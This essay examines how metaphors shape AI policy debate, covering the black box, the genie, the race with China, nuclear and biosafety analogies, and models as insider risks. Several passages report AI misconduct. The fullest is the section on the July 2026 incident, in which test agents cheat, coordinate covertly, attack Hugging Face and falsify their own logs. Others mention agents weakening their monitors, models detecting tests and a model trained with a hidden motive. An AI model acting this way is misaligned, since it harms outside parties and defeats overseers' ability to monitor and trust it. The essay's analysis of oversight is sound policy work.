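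Researchers may also find meaning where there isn't any. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs that it was responding to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, pointed to similar results in AI, where common methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks that contain only random numbers. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Regulators should want the same before accepting an explanation as evidence.

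On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its aim of fully understanding how a network works. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while turning internal activity into text was going well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

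The need has become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Engineers who rely on reading that reasoning will miss more of what the model is doing. The black box is now partly readable, but newer models do more of their reasoning inside it, where engineers can study it only with these imperfect tools.

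### Whether the phrase excuses developers

Critics say "black box" makes opacity sound like a fact of nature. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message* argues that AI companies benefit when the public can't tell what is unknowable from what nobody has yet spent the money to find out. Companies hold unpublished research, monitoring logs and the results of staged attacks on their own systems. They publish some other information only on the day a model is released, too late for outsiders to object beforehand. The complexity of neural networks causes none of this opacity. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* adds that the industry presents a statistical problem as a story about machines making moral choices, when the model is only producing language that fits the scenario in its prompt.

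The examples of secrecy are convincing, so regulators should ask which kind of opacity a company means when it claims ignorance. The argument about stories explains recent incidents less well. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had received routine instructions, so a dramatic prompt doesn't explain what they did. It is also hard to show that companies depend on the phrase to avoid responsibility. Andreessen Horowitz argued for lighter rules by claiming that AI was not a black box. The American credit guidance also shows that a regulator can accept that a model is opaque and still refuse to treat that as an excuse.

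### Explaining one decision

The other complaint is that the metaphor leads regulators to ask for explanations of single decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed a practical form of such explanations in 2017. A bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns something useful without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings. But alignment risk concerns what a system tends to pursue across many situations, including ones that no applicant will ask about.

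In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking programming conventions. Someone who asked about a single recipe might get a reasonable answer about flavour, but auditors succeeded only if they found the motive that linked all the habits. Without access to the training data that had created the motive, auditors using the text-explanation method succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors who had other tools. The method was an improvement, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts on a model built for the exercise.

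The complaint is a reasonable criticism of the laws, but it puts slightly too much blame on the metaphor. Lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit decades before anyone applied the rule to neural networks, and data protection law exists to protect individuals. Regulators who borrowed from those fields got a remedy designed for individual cases, whereas the engineer in Ashby's account of the black box wanted to know how the whole box worked.

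### The case for testing before release

The black box metaphor, if taken seriously, gives regulators their strongest reason to demand tests before release. If engineers could predict a model's behaviour from its design, reviewing the design might be enough. Because engineers can't, someone has to test the model, preferably before millions of people use it. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs based on trials when the mechanism is uncertain. On this view, a developer that admits it doesn't understand its model has accepted a duty to test it, and must show that it is safe enough.

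However, Anthropic's figures suggest that AI models, unlike aspirin, fairly often recognise when they are being tested. Interpretability can help here. Nanda, whom Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A regulator could therefore reasonably stop a release because researchers had found signs of deception inside a model, but it shouldn't approve one just because they had looked and found none.

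## "Cambrian explosion", "genie" and "race": the view that AI's growth cannot be held back

The power to stop the release of an AI model achieves little if the technology will spread anyway, as several borrowed metaphors suggest it will. Writers on business and economics have compared AI with the Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution, while senators and their witnesses have called it a genie out of its bottle, a gold rush or a race with China. People who use these metaphors tend to agree that nobody can stop AI's growth, but they disagree about whether governments can steer it.

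### From early animals to robots

About half a billion years ago, animal life diversified over millions of years, which is very fast by geological standards. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) calls the evolution of vision one of the most provocative of the many causes biologists have proposed. Animals that could see were much better at hunting and finding mates. On this hypothesis, their prey then needed armour, speed or somewhere to hide, so each advance in one species put pressure on others to change.

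Gill Pratt had recently run a robotics contest for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and thought robots might be approaching a similar burst. Computing, data storage and communications had been improving exponentially, and Pratt expected two newer technologies to build on them. Deep learning lets a machine learn from experience and apply the lessons to unfamiliar situations. "Cloud robotics" lets robots use the internet to draw on shared memory and computing power.

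A robot connected in this way could look up what had worked in a similar situation instead of calculating every movement from scratch. It could also practise in simulation, learn from people and pass its experience to other robots at high speed. The argument depends mostly on this last ability. An animal that learns to open a shell can teach only the animals near it, if it can teach at all, but a robot that learned to open an awkward door could send the skill to every robot of its kind. Better robots would find more buyers, more robots would gather more experience, and the next generation would improve faster.

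Pratt wrote that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict" (quoted in Hsu, *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*). He also warned that robots might make many workers redundant and leave an economy like the music business, with "superstar wages" for a few people and little for the rest. One remedy he considered was for everyone to own a robot, which would require some way of distributing "robot capital" at the start. He still thought there was reason to embrace the change.

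The writer Martin Ford soon applied the phrase to software. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-read* reproduced, he predicted "a Cambrian explosion of applications", a nearly limitless number of specialised programs that would eventually take over almost any routine work. Ford's version left out vision, the mechanism in Pratt's comparison, and used "Cambrian explosion" to mean little more than many new things appearing at once.

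There is no sign that "Cambrian explosion" caught on with lawmakers. A search of congressional hearing records returned 20 excerpts, but none contained the phrase, and neither did long passages of three Senate hearings on AI in 2023. The search did not cover every transcript in full, so a legislator or witness may have used it. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a clear chance to use it before the Senate in September 2023, and its chief scientist, William Dally, talked about a genie instead.

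### Evolution as a promise and a warning

Calling AI's growth a Cambrian explosion suggests variety and abundance, but it also suggests that nobody is responsible. The original Cambrian explosion was a natural event that no one designed and no authority could have prevented. AI systems, however, come from companies that decide what to train, how many chips to buy and when to release the result. Someone who thinks of AI as an event in nature may forget that those companies could decide otherwise.

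Comparisons of AI to the Cambrian explosion usually leave out extinction. Trilobites were among the most successful animals of the Cambrian seas, and none survive. An investor may be content to think of extinct species as failed start-ups, but the analogy is more troubling if humans are one of those species. The hypothesis that the evolution of vision set off the Cambrian explosion is largely about animals becoming better predators.

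Robots that share their experience can also share mistakes, a drawback that the biological metaphor obscures. A disease will often spare some members of a species because they vary, but a faulty lesson could reach an entire fleet of identical robots overnight.

People worried about alignment risk have drawn the opposite lesson from evolutionary biology. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who want sex, company and status, and who use contraception. Training an AI system to earn high scores might likewise leave it pursuing something else. In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks added the argument that competition between companies and between armies would select for systems that deceive people and gain power.

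Biology can't show which lesson is right. Developers test, retrain and discard their models, so their work is more like dog breeding than natural selection. That is somewhat reassuring, but by selecting bulldogs for flat faces, breeders also gave them trouble breathing.

### The genie and the bottle

Dally told the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology on September 12, 2023, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said that researchers had published the algorithms, that anyone could send the software across the world at the press of a button, and that many of the tools and models were open-source. He added that no nation or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development, and that other countries would build AI systems with or without American components.

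Dally was right about what people had already published, but his case was weaker for future models, which need large numbers of specialised processors. Three earlier witnesses had told the same subcommittee that hardware did give governments some control. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the chip supply chain and the limited number of competitive processors could help the United States set international standards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there were substantially more bottlenecks in hardware than in software. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developing independent hardware would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than most criminals could spend. Nvidia sells these processors and stood to lose business if governments restricted them, which is a reason to give the other witnesses' account some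 weight, though it doesn't refute Dally.

Dally's metaphor also fitted badly with the rest of his statement. Moments earlier he had called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", but a genie is dangerous because of what it does after it escapes. In many stories it grants a wish exactly as worded, with results the wisher never wanted, much as a misaligned AI system might. Dally used the image of escape but ignored the genie's ability to act on its own. He assured senators that "humans will always decide how much decision-making power to cede to AI models". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody had decided to let them do it.

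Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had used the same metaphor in May, but he thought AI's unstoppable advance made regulation more urgent. "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle", he told Gary Marcus, and there was no way to stop AI moving forward. He then asked what sort of agency Congress should create. A few minutes earlier, he had compared AI with the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing.

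Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that could improve themselves, which did not exist at the time. This version is more useful to a legislator than Dally's or Booker's, because whether AI in general has escaped matters less than which systems already exist. A government can't make people forget a published algorithm, but it can still set conditions on the next model a company wants to train.

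The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, used a different metaphor when he opened the September hearing, warning that if Congress "let this horse get out of the barn", AI would be even harder to contain than social media. Dally then told him, in effect, that it had already left. They disagreed about how much of the technology was still in the hands of companies that the United States could regulate, a factual question that neither metaphor helped them settle. In 2024 Blumenthal told two witnesses that their testimony had assured him the horse was not out of the barn, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He feared that Congress would still do too little, too late.

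### Blumenthal's gold rush

Blumenthal's other metaphor was the gold rush. On July 25, 2023, he responded to the experts who wanted to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then compared the industry to the Wild West, where "there are no rules, and everybody's trying to get to the gold" with few law enforcers to prevent crime. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) notes that two of the three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter asking for a pause. Leach groups the genie and gold rush remarks together as claims that AI is inevitable.

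Later that afternoon Blumenthal used the gold rush to argue for legislation. Seven companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, but he thought such commitments were insufficient because companies under economic pressure "can cut corners. Again, the Gold Rush." In 2024 he mentioned the gold rush again, alongside "overwhelming" incentives for a race to the bottom.

The two uses are compatible up to a point. A sheriff can enforce the law in a mining town without forbidding anyone to dig. In his opening statement, Blumenthal had called AI's progress "an inexorable flow of development" and then asked for a licensing system, outside audits and a new agency. But a licensing authority must be able to refuse a licence, and a company without one would have to stop, so his proposal assumed that government could halt particular projects. He may have been right that a pause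 was politically hopeless, but the gold rush comparison doesn't show that it was impossible.

Gold is inert, so the danger in a gold rush comes from the miners. Comparing AI development to a gold rush therefore draws attention to reckless companies and away from what their systems might do by themselves. Blumenthal also worried about the systems, but he had to describe that danger in other terms. At the same hearing he spoke of a device "programmed to resist any turning off", though a system could also learn that resistance in training.

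### Opposite policies for the same race

Members of both parties say the United States is in a race with China. On May 16, 2023, the day of the first hearing, Blumenthal told NPR (2023) that the country was "potentially involved in an AI race with China". He concluded that the president had to help make AI policy, and he worried that the armed forces weren't adopting AI quickly enough. He did not conclude that regulation would slow the country down, and told the subcommittee that day that safeguards were "how we can lead the world in technology and science", since people wouldn't accept technology they didn't trust.

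In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that copying European-style rules would set the United States back in the race against China, Tech Policy Press reported from a hearing on AI competitiveness. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in 2023, he suggested licensing the most capable models and also said that American leadership was critical. At the 2025 hearing, he and other executives defended the industry more forcefully against calls for regulation and asked for investment in infrastructure and training.

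According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025), Republicans at a House hearing that May criticised the European Union's AI Act and stressed their wish to stay ahead of China. In June, John Moolenaar opened another hearing by calling the leadership of AI "a defining question for this century". The official transcript of that hearing is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025).

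Republicans have drawn different conclusions from competition with China. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at Blumenthal's hearings, asked in July 2023 whether the United States should restrict or ban AI components made in China, and called for "strategic decoupling" throughout the supply chain. He also co-sponsored Blumenthal's plan for licences and an independent oversight body. Cruz, by contrast, saw competition with China as a reason to regulate American companies less.

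The word "race" makes slowing down alone look foolish, because a runner who stops loses, but it doesn't determine the policy. Blumenthal and Cruz disagreed about safety rules, but neither proposed that the United States give up the lead.

Speakers also use "race" to describe competition among companies rather than with China. Amodei told the July hearing that Anthropic hoped to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies would copy one another's precautions, while Blumenthal feared a race to the bottom, in which they would abandon them. If American developers are cutting corners mainly to beat one another, a rule that binds all of them could slow them all without putting any at a disadvantage to its American rivals.

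### Whether the race is literal

Some people would object that "race" is an accurate description. China has declared its aim to lead the world in AI, and Russell told the July hearing that the Chinese government was probably investing more than the American government, though China's private sector was investing less. Both countries want many of the same chips and skills. An advantage in cyberattack or weapons design would matter as soon as one side had it, even if the contest never ended. Britain and Germany had no finish line when they competed to build battleships before the First World War, and historians still call that a race. If one country stopped while the other carried on, the balance between them would change, whatever word people used for the competition.

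That is a strong argument that the rivalry is real, but a weaker guide to how fast anyone should go, which depends on how close the competitor is and what the two are competing for. Russell had visited China's main AI institutions a month before he testified, and he thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He described most of the Chinese systems he knew as inferior copies, and named Britain as America's closest competitor in basic research. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since come much closer, but politicians were already talking about a race when Russell thought the main opponent was well behind.

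It is even less clear what the two countries are competing for. Many people would say artificial general intelligence, but companies define that term differently. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google describes AI that aims to mimic the abilities of the human brain. A country could reach one of these goals without the other. It could also lead in research but trail in factories, or sell the most popular chatbot but have the less capable army. Without an agreed finish line, nobody can say when the race is over, so politicians can always cite it as a reason to postpone precautions.

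Alignment risk also makes AI development unlike an ordinary race, in which the prize is safe for the winner to collect. A country that was first to build a system it couldn't control would have won nothing, and its rival might suffer too. In July 2023 Bengio raised a different danger, that a democracy with sole control of a superhuman AI might later cease to be a democracy. He therefore wanted several allied countries to work on defences together, so that the others could resist if one of them went bad.

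Bengio also wanted an agreement with China on basic safety measures. Such an agreement is compatible with a race, since even fierce rivals in motor racing submit their cars for inspection. But race organisers can disqualify a team, and no organisation has that power over both the United States and China.

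## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, pandemics and dangerous laboratories

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power among ordinary people, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he thought nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended partly on what Americans did next. Sam Altman of OpenAI later told the senators that AI could be "a printing press moment", but he also recommended the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for regulating it.

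Licensing AI looks very different depending on whether AI is compared to the printing press or to a nuclear reactor. People now remember England's licensing of printers, which lasted until 1695, as censorship, but few think of reactor licences that way.

### Institutions to copy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit to weigh it, take samples and fit seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know what size of discrepancy matters. It can't punish a country that cheats, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council.

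An AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to find the data centres that could train an advanced model and learn what they were training. Counting processors is a bit like counting uranium, but finding out what the processors are doing is much harder, because the same machines could train a medical system or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would need to see data, code and finished models, which companies guard closely. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency set up on the same terms might inspect every country except those with the most advanced AI.

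Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, looked to a different nuclear institution, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews a plant's design and site, licenses it, and stations inspectors there while it runs. He returned to Hawley's mention of the bomb, added that nuclear power might help with climate change, and pointed out that nobody can just decide to build a reactor. Graham wanted an agency that could give an AI company a licence and take it away, and both Altman and Gary Marcus agreed. He moved from the bomb to licensing within a few sentences, but the metaphor didn't necessarily produce the proposal, since Altman had already suggested licences in his opening statement.

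An agency of this kind would have to inspect test results and safeguards, because how a language model works internally is still largely unknown. Nuclear regulators mostly don't have this problem, since engineers can calculate what a reactor will do when a pump fails.

Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Drug companies usually run drug trials themselves. They give a new drug to a few dozen people to look for harm, then to hundreds of patients, and then often to thousands, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator reviews the plans and results and decides whether the benefits for a specific disease outweigh the risks.

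An AI regulator would have to examine the model as customers will use it, with access to their files and accounts. It would also have to decide what the model is for. A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, but one customer may use a language model to write poems and another may use it to run payroll. Drug trials can start small because a drug generally harms only the people who take it, whereas a model with internet access can harm people outside the trial while it is under way.

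Marcus also suggested an organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, that would be "global, international, and neutral" but devoted to AI safety. CERN's member states pay for machines that none of them would build alone, and its scientists publish what they find. Senator Dick Durbin called it "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose", which made it sound more like the IAEA, although CERN does not carry out inspections. An AI version would need computing power and access to advanced models to study why they misbehave, but it would have no authority to stop a company releasing one. When Durbin asked how an international body could get that authority, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade.

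In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas warned that proposals modelled on bodies such as the IAEA and CERN carry implicit comparisons, which influence whether people think a new global institution for AI is necessary and feasible. Proposing an IAEA for AI assumes that inspectors can find the dangerous ingredient, while a proposal for a CERN assumes that the main obstacle is ignorance and that governments will act on what the scientists learn.

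### The one-sentence statement

On May 30, two weeks after the hearing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and hundreds of others also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun, who worked at Meta, did not sign the statement.

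The statement compares how much attention these dangers deserve but does not specify how AI might cause extinction. One signatory could have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and another of a system that escaped human control. The statement proposes no institution or rule. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter calling for a six-month pause, but this statement contains no call to stop anything. Its brevity made it easy to sign but also meant that it gave legislators very little guidance.

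### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic borrowed a mechanism from laboratories as well as a comparison. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels of American laboratories. Each biosafety level is a set of precautions, chosen according to the danger of the organism and of the work. At the lowest level, staff work at an open bench with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. At the highest, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through airtight cabinets.

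In the 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and the precautions it required. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act autonomously.

Anthropic revised the scheme in October 2024 so that each level referred only to a set of precautions. A "capability threshold" now triggered the next level, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wanted to make a biological weapon. The company had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold or apply stronger safeguards. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The precautions included filters on what the model would discuss, checks on users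 who wanted an exemption, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and better protection against theft.

Anthropic's original policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, which is one form of alignment risk. The October 2024 revision made that ability a "checkpoint", which called for further tests but didn't automatically raise the safety level. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, as first defined, didn't justify ASL-3.

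In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

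The rewritten policy keeps the levels mainly as names for the safeguards Anthropic applies to its existing models. For future models, the company found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead describes what a developer should be able to argue once its models reach any of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

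The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2.

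This departs from biosafety, where a laboratory that lacks the right equipment for Ebola may not work with it, even if a laboratory abroad does so carelessly. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI preferred honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how its competitors responded. Anthropic has since gone further than a reader of the new policy might have expected. On November 30 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

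### A pathogen does not know about the test

Even a strict version of the levels would have had a weakness that biosafety doesn't have, because language models sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently during them. A virus may mutate or grow differently in a dish than in a lung, but it can't recognise that it is being tested. In its 2026 policy Anthropic wrote that it couldn't guarantee it would always be able to make the case against sabotage, because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

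The policy also anticipates that AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, in which case the systems being assessed could have tampered with the evidence. The August report already includes a section by Claude reviewing the assessment of risk from misaligned models, whereas a virus can't contribute to a laboratory's safety report.

The purpose of containment differs too. A laboratory contains Ebola so that scientists can study it, and nobody plans to distribute it, whereas an AI company wants millions of people to use its model. Most of the ASL-3 precautions therefore dealt with users and thieves outside the company, and biosafety offers little guidance on them.

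### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability in which the company meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based on six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR. Some agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and more than half of them joined the attack.

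The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they were very interested in how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and managed it on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

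OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Within a week, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used the phrase without quotation marks. The phrase suggests that worse may follow and that there is still time to change course, which is probably what OpenAI meant. But it also makes an accident sound like a message from somebody else. A ship's crew fires a warning shot on purpose and aims to miss, whereas nobody at OpenAI ordered this attack, and it hit another company's servers.

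A laboratory leak would be a closer comparison, because it would lead people to ask what the staff had noticed and when. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but that the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was. The company then "quarantined" the model most responsible, a term it borrowed from medicine.

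### Models as insiders

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, compared advanced AI models to insider risks. In corporate security, an insider risk is a person with legitimate access who might do damage, such as an employee who steals files, makes a bad mistake or loses a password to a criminal. Companies deal with this by checking identities, limiting what each person can open and keeping logs. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) urged them to treat models the same way, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

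Nadella wanted the controls on a model to sit outside it, where it can't alter them. He said that no model should check its own work, and that every significant action should leave a record the model can't tamper with. He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026) made this the headline of a report for The Next Web, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

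The comparison suits the July incident, since a tamper-proof record is the obvious remedy for agents that falsify transcripts. It also avoids the argument about whether a model can have intentions, because a company limits an employee's access without first deciding whether the employee is malicious. Nadella said explicitly that he was "setting aside the hard problem of alignment". His principles are a way to manage models that may be misaligned, but they don't correct the misalignment. They also suit Microsoft's business, which includes selling software for managing identities and permissions, but they may still be sound.

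But a human insider can fear prison, and rarely has hundreds of colleagues who will join in within hours. An emergency brake is also useful only if someone knows when to pull it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

Anthropic had applied the idea to AI before Nadella did. In May 2025, when the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, it meant people. By July 2026 its policy included a plan to monitor all its critical AI development for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

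### What the comparisons do well

People who use these comparisons assume that the harm could be very large and that someone should check for danger before any harm occurs. Operators need a licence before they start a reactor, drug companies need approval before they sell a drug, and laboratories install airlocks before a virus arrives. Someone who calls AI a parrot or asks for a nutrition label may also favour testing before release, but has to argue for it separately.

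Comparisons with nuclear weapons and pandemics also make it easier to justify preparing for an event of unknown probability. Governments, for example, stockpile vaccines without knowing when the next pandemic will come. Legislators can also study the records of the institutions that already manage these dangers, including their failures, instead of designing an AI agency from nothing.

Some current proposals look much like nuclear practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation on risk assessment, testing, the pace of development and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do a comparable job at power plants. An evaluator already inside OpenAI in May might have noticed the message board, or at least asked about it, though that is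 a guess.

### Objections and replies

Inspectors can keep count of uranium because it is heavy and radioactive, and enriching it takes a large plant. They can't keep count of an AI model in the same way, because someone can copy a finished model onto a few drives and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The usual proposal is to count processors instead, which supports checks before and during training but not afterwards. Even that won't work indefinitely, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware.

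Durbin doubted the nuclear examples for another reason. The US government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one", whereas private companies were developing AI and nothing confined it to one country. Drug regulation is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a government can impose checks on an industry that already exists. Companies had been selling medicines to Americans for generations when Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale. It did so in 1938, only after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people.

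A more serious objection to the nuclear comparison, for alignment risk, is that a bomb has no aims. It goes off by accident or because somebody sets it off, so arms inspectors worry about the intentions of the government that holds it. An official who thinks of AI as a bomb will ask who has it and may assume that it is safe in the right hands, but in July 2026 the company that had the agents was the one that built them.

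Defenders of the weapons comparison can reply that they mean only the scale of the harm, which is how the 2023 statement used nuclear war. They can also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, which can run out of control without anyone wanting it to. The reactor is a better comparison, but it doesn't hide its faults from its operators. Only the comparison with an insider allows for a system that conceals what it is doing, and it conveys less about catastrophe than the others. Anyone who wants legislators to understand both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of concealment may need two metaphors.

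The remaining objection is that talk of weapons encourages secrecy and rivalry. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it was created. If officials treated AI models that way, they might shut out the independent scientists whom Marcus wanted to let in. In Maas's survey, nuclear weapons illustrate the idea of AI as a "critical strategic asset", which a country wants to have before its enemies do. On that reading, the comparison with nuclear weapons supports trying to win the AI race with China.

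In disease control, by contrast, governments must report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Nadella similarly called on companies to tell the people affected about failures and share the lessons across the industry. A company can be open about an accident while keeping the details of an attack method secret.

Nuclear rivals have also cooperated. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, while still supporting limits on exports to the country. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States alone had more than 20,000 warheads by the time the Soviet hotline was set up.

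## Do metaphors change what people want from government?

Someone who compares AI to a nuclear reactor presumably hopes listeners will want the government to license it like one. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors can change policy preferences this way, though their best-known experiments are about crime.

### A beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports an experiment in which 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student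 had read. The coders counted hiring police or building prisons as enforcement, and reducing poverty or improving schools as reform.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected people to deal with crime as they would deal with a real beast or virus. In a preliminary survey, people wanted to catch a beast and kill or cage it, but they wanted to find the source of a virus and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern, with 74% of those who read about crime as a beast choosing enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus.

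If the word never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, these figures mean that, out of 100 people, 56 would choose enforcement whichever word they read, 26 would choose reform, and the other 18 would choose differently depending on the word. That is a large effect for such a small change in the text, but a majority would still choose enforcement with either word.

Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the paragraph. Most pointed to the crime figures, which can't explain the difference because both groups read the same figures.

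Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online. In one, they changed a single word, describing crime as either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. Of the people who read "beast", 71% chose enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Many people had only asked for more police, which could mean either arresting criminals or deterring crime. When the researchers accounted for what each person thought police were for, the figures fell to 59% and 37%, so a majority of those who read "virus" favoured reform.

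The words "beast" and "virus" had no effect when people only supplied a synonym for one of them before reading a paragraph without the metaphor, or when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. A reader who already has a virus in mind may understand "the city's defense systems have weakened" differently from one who is thinking of a beast.

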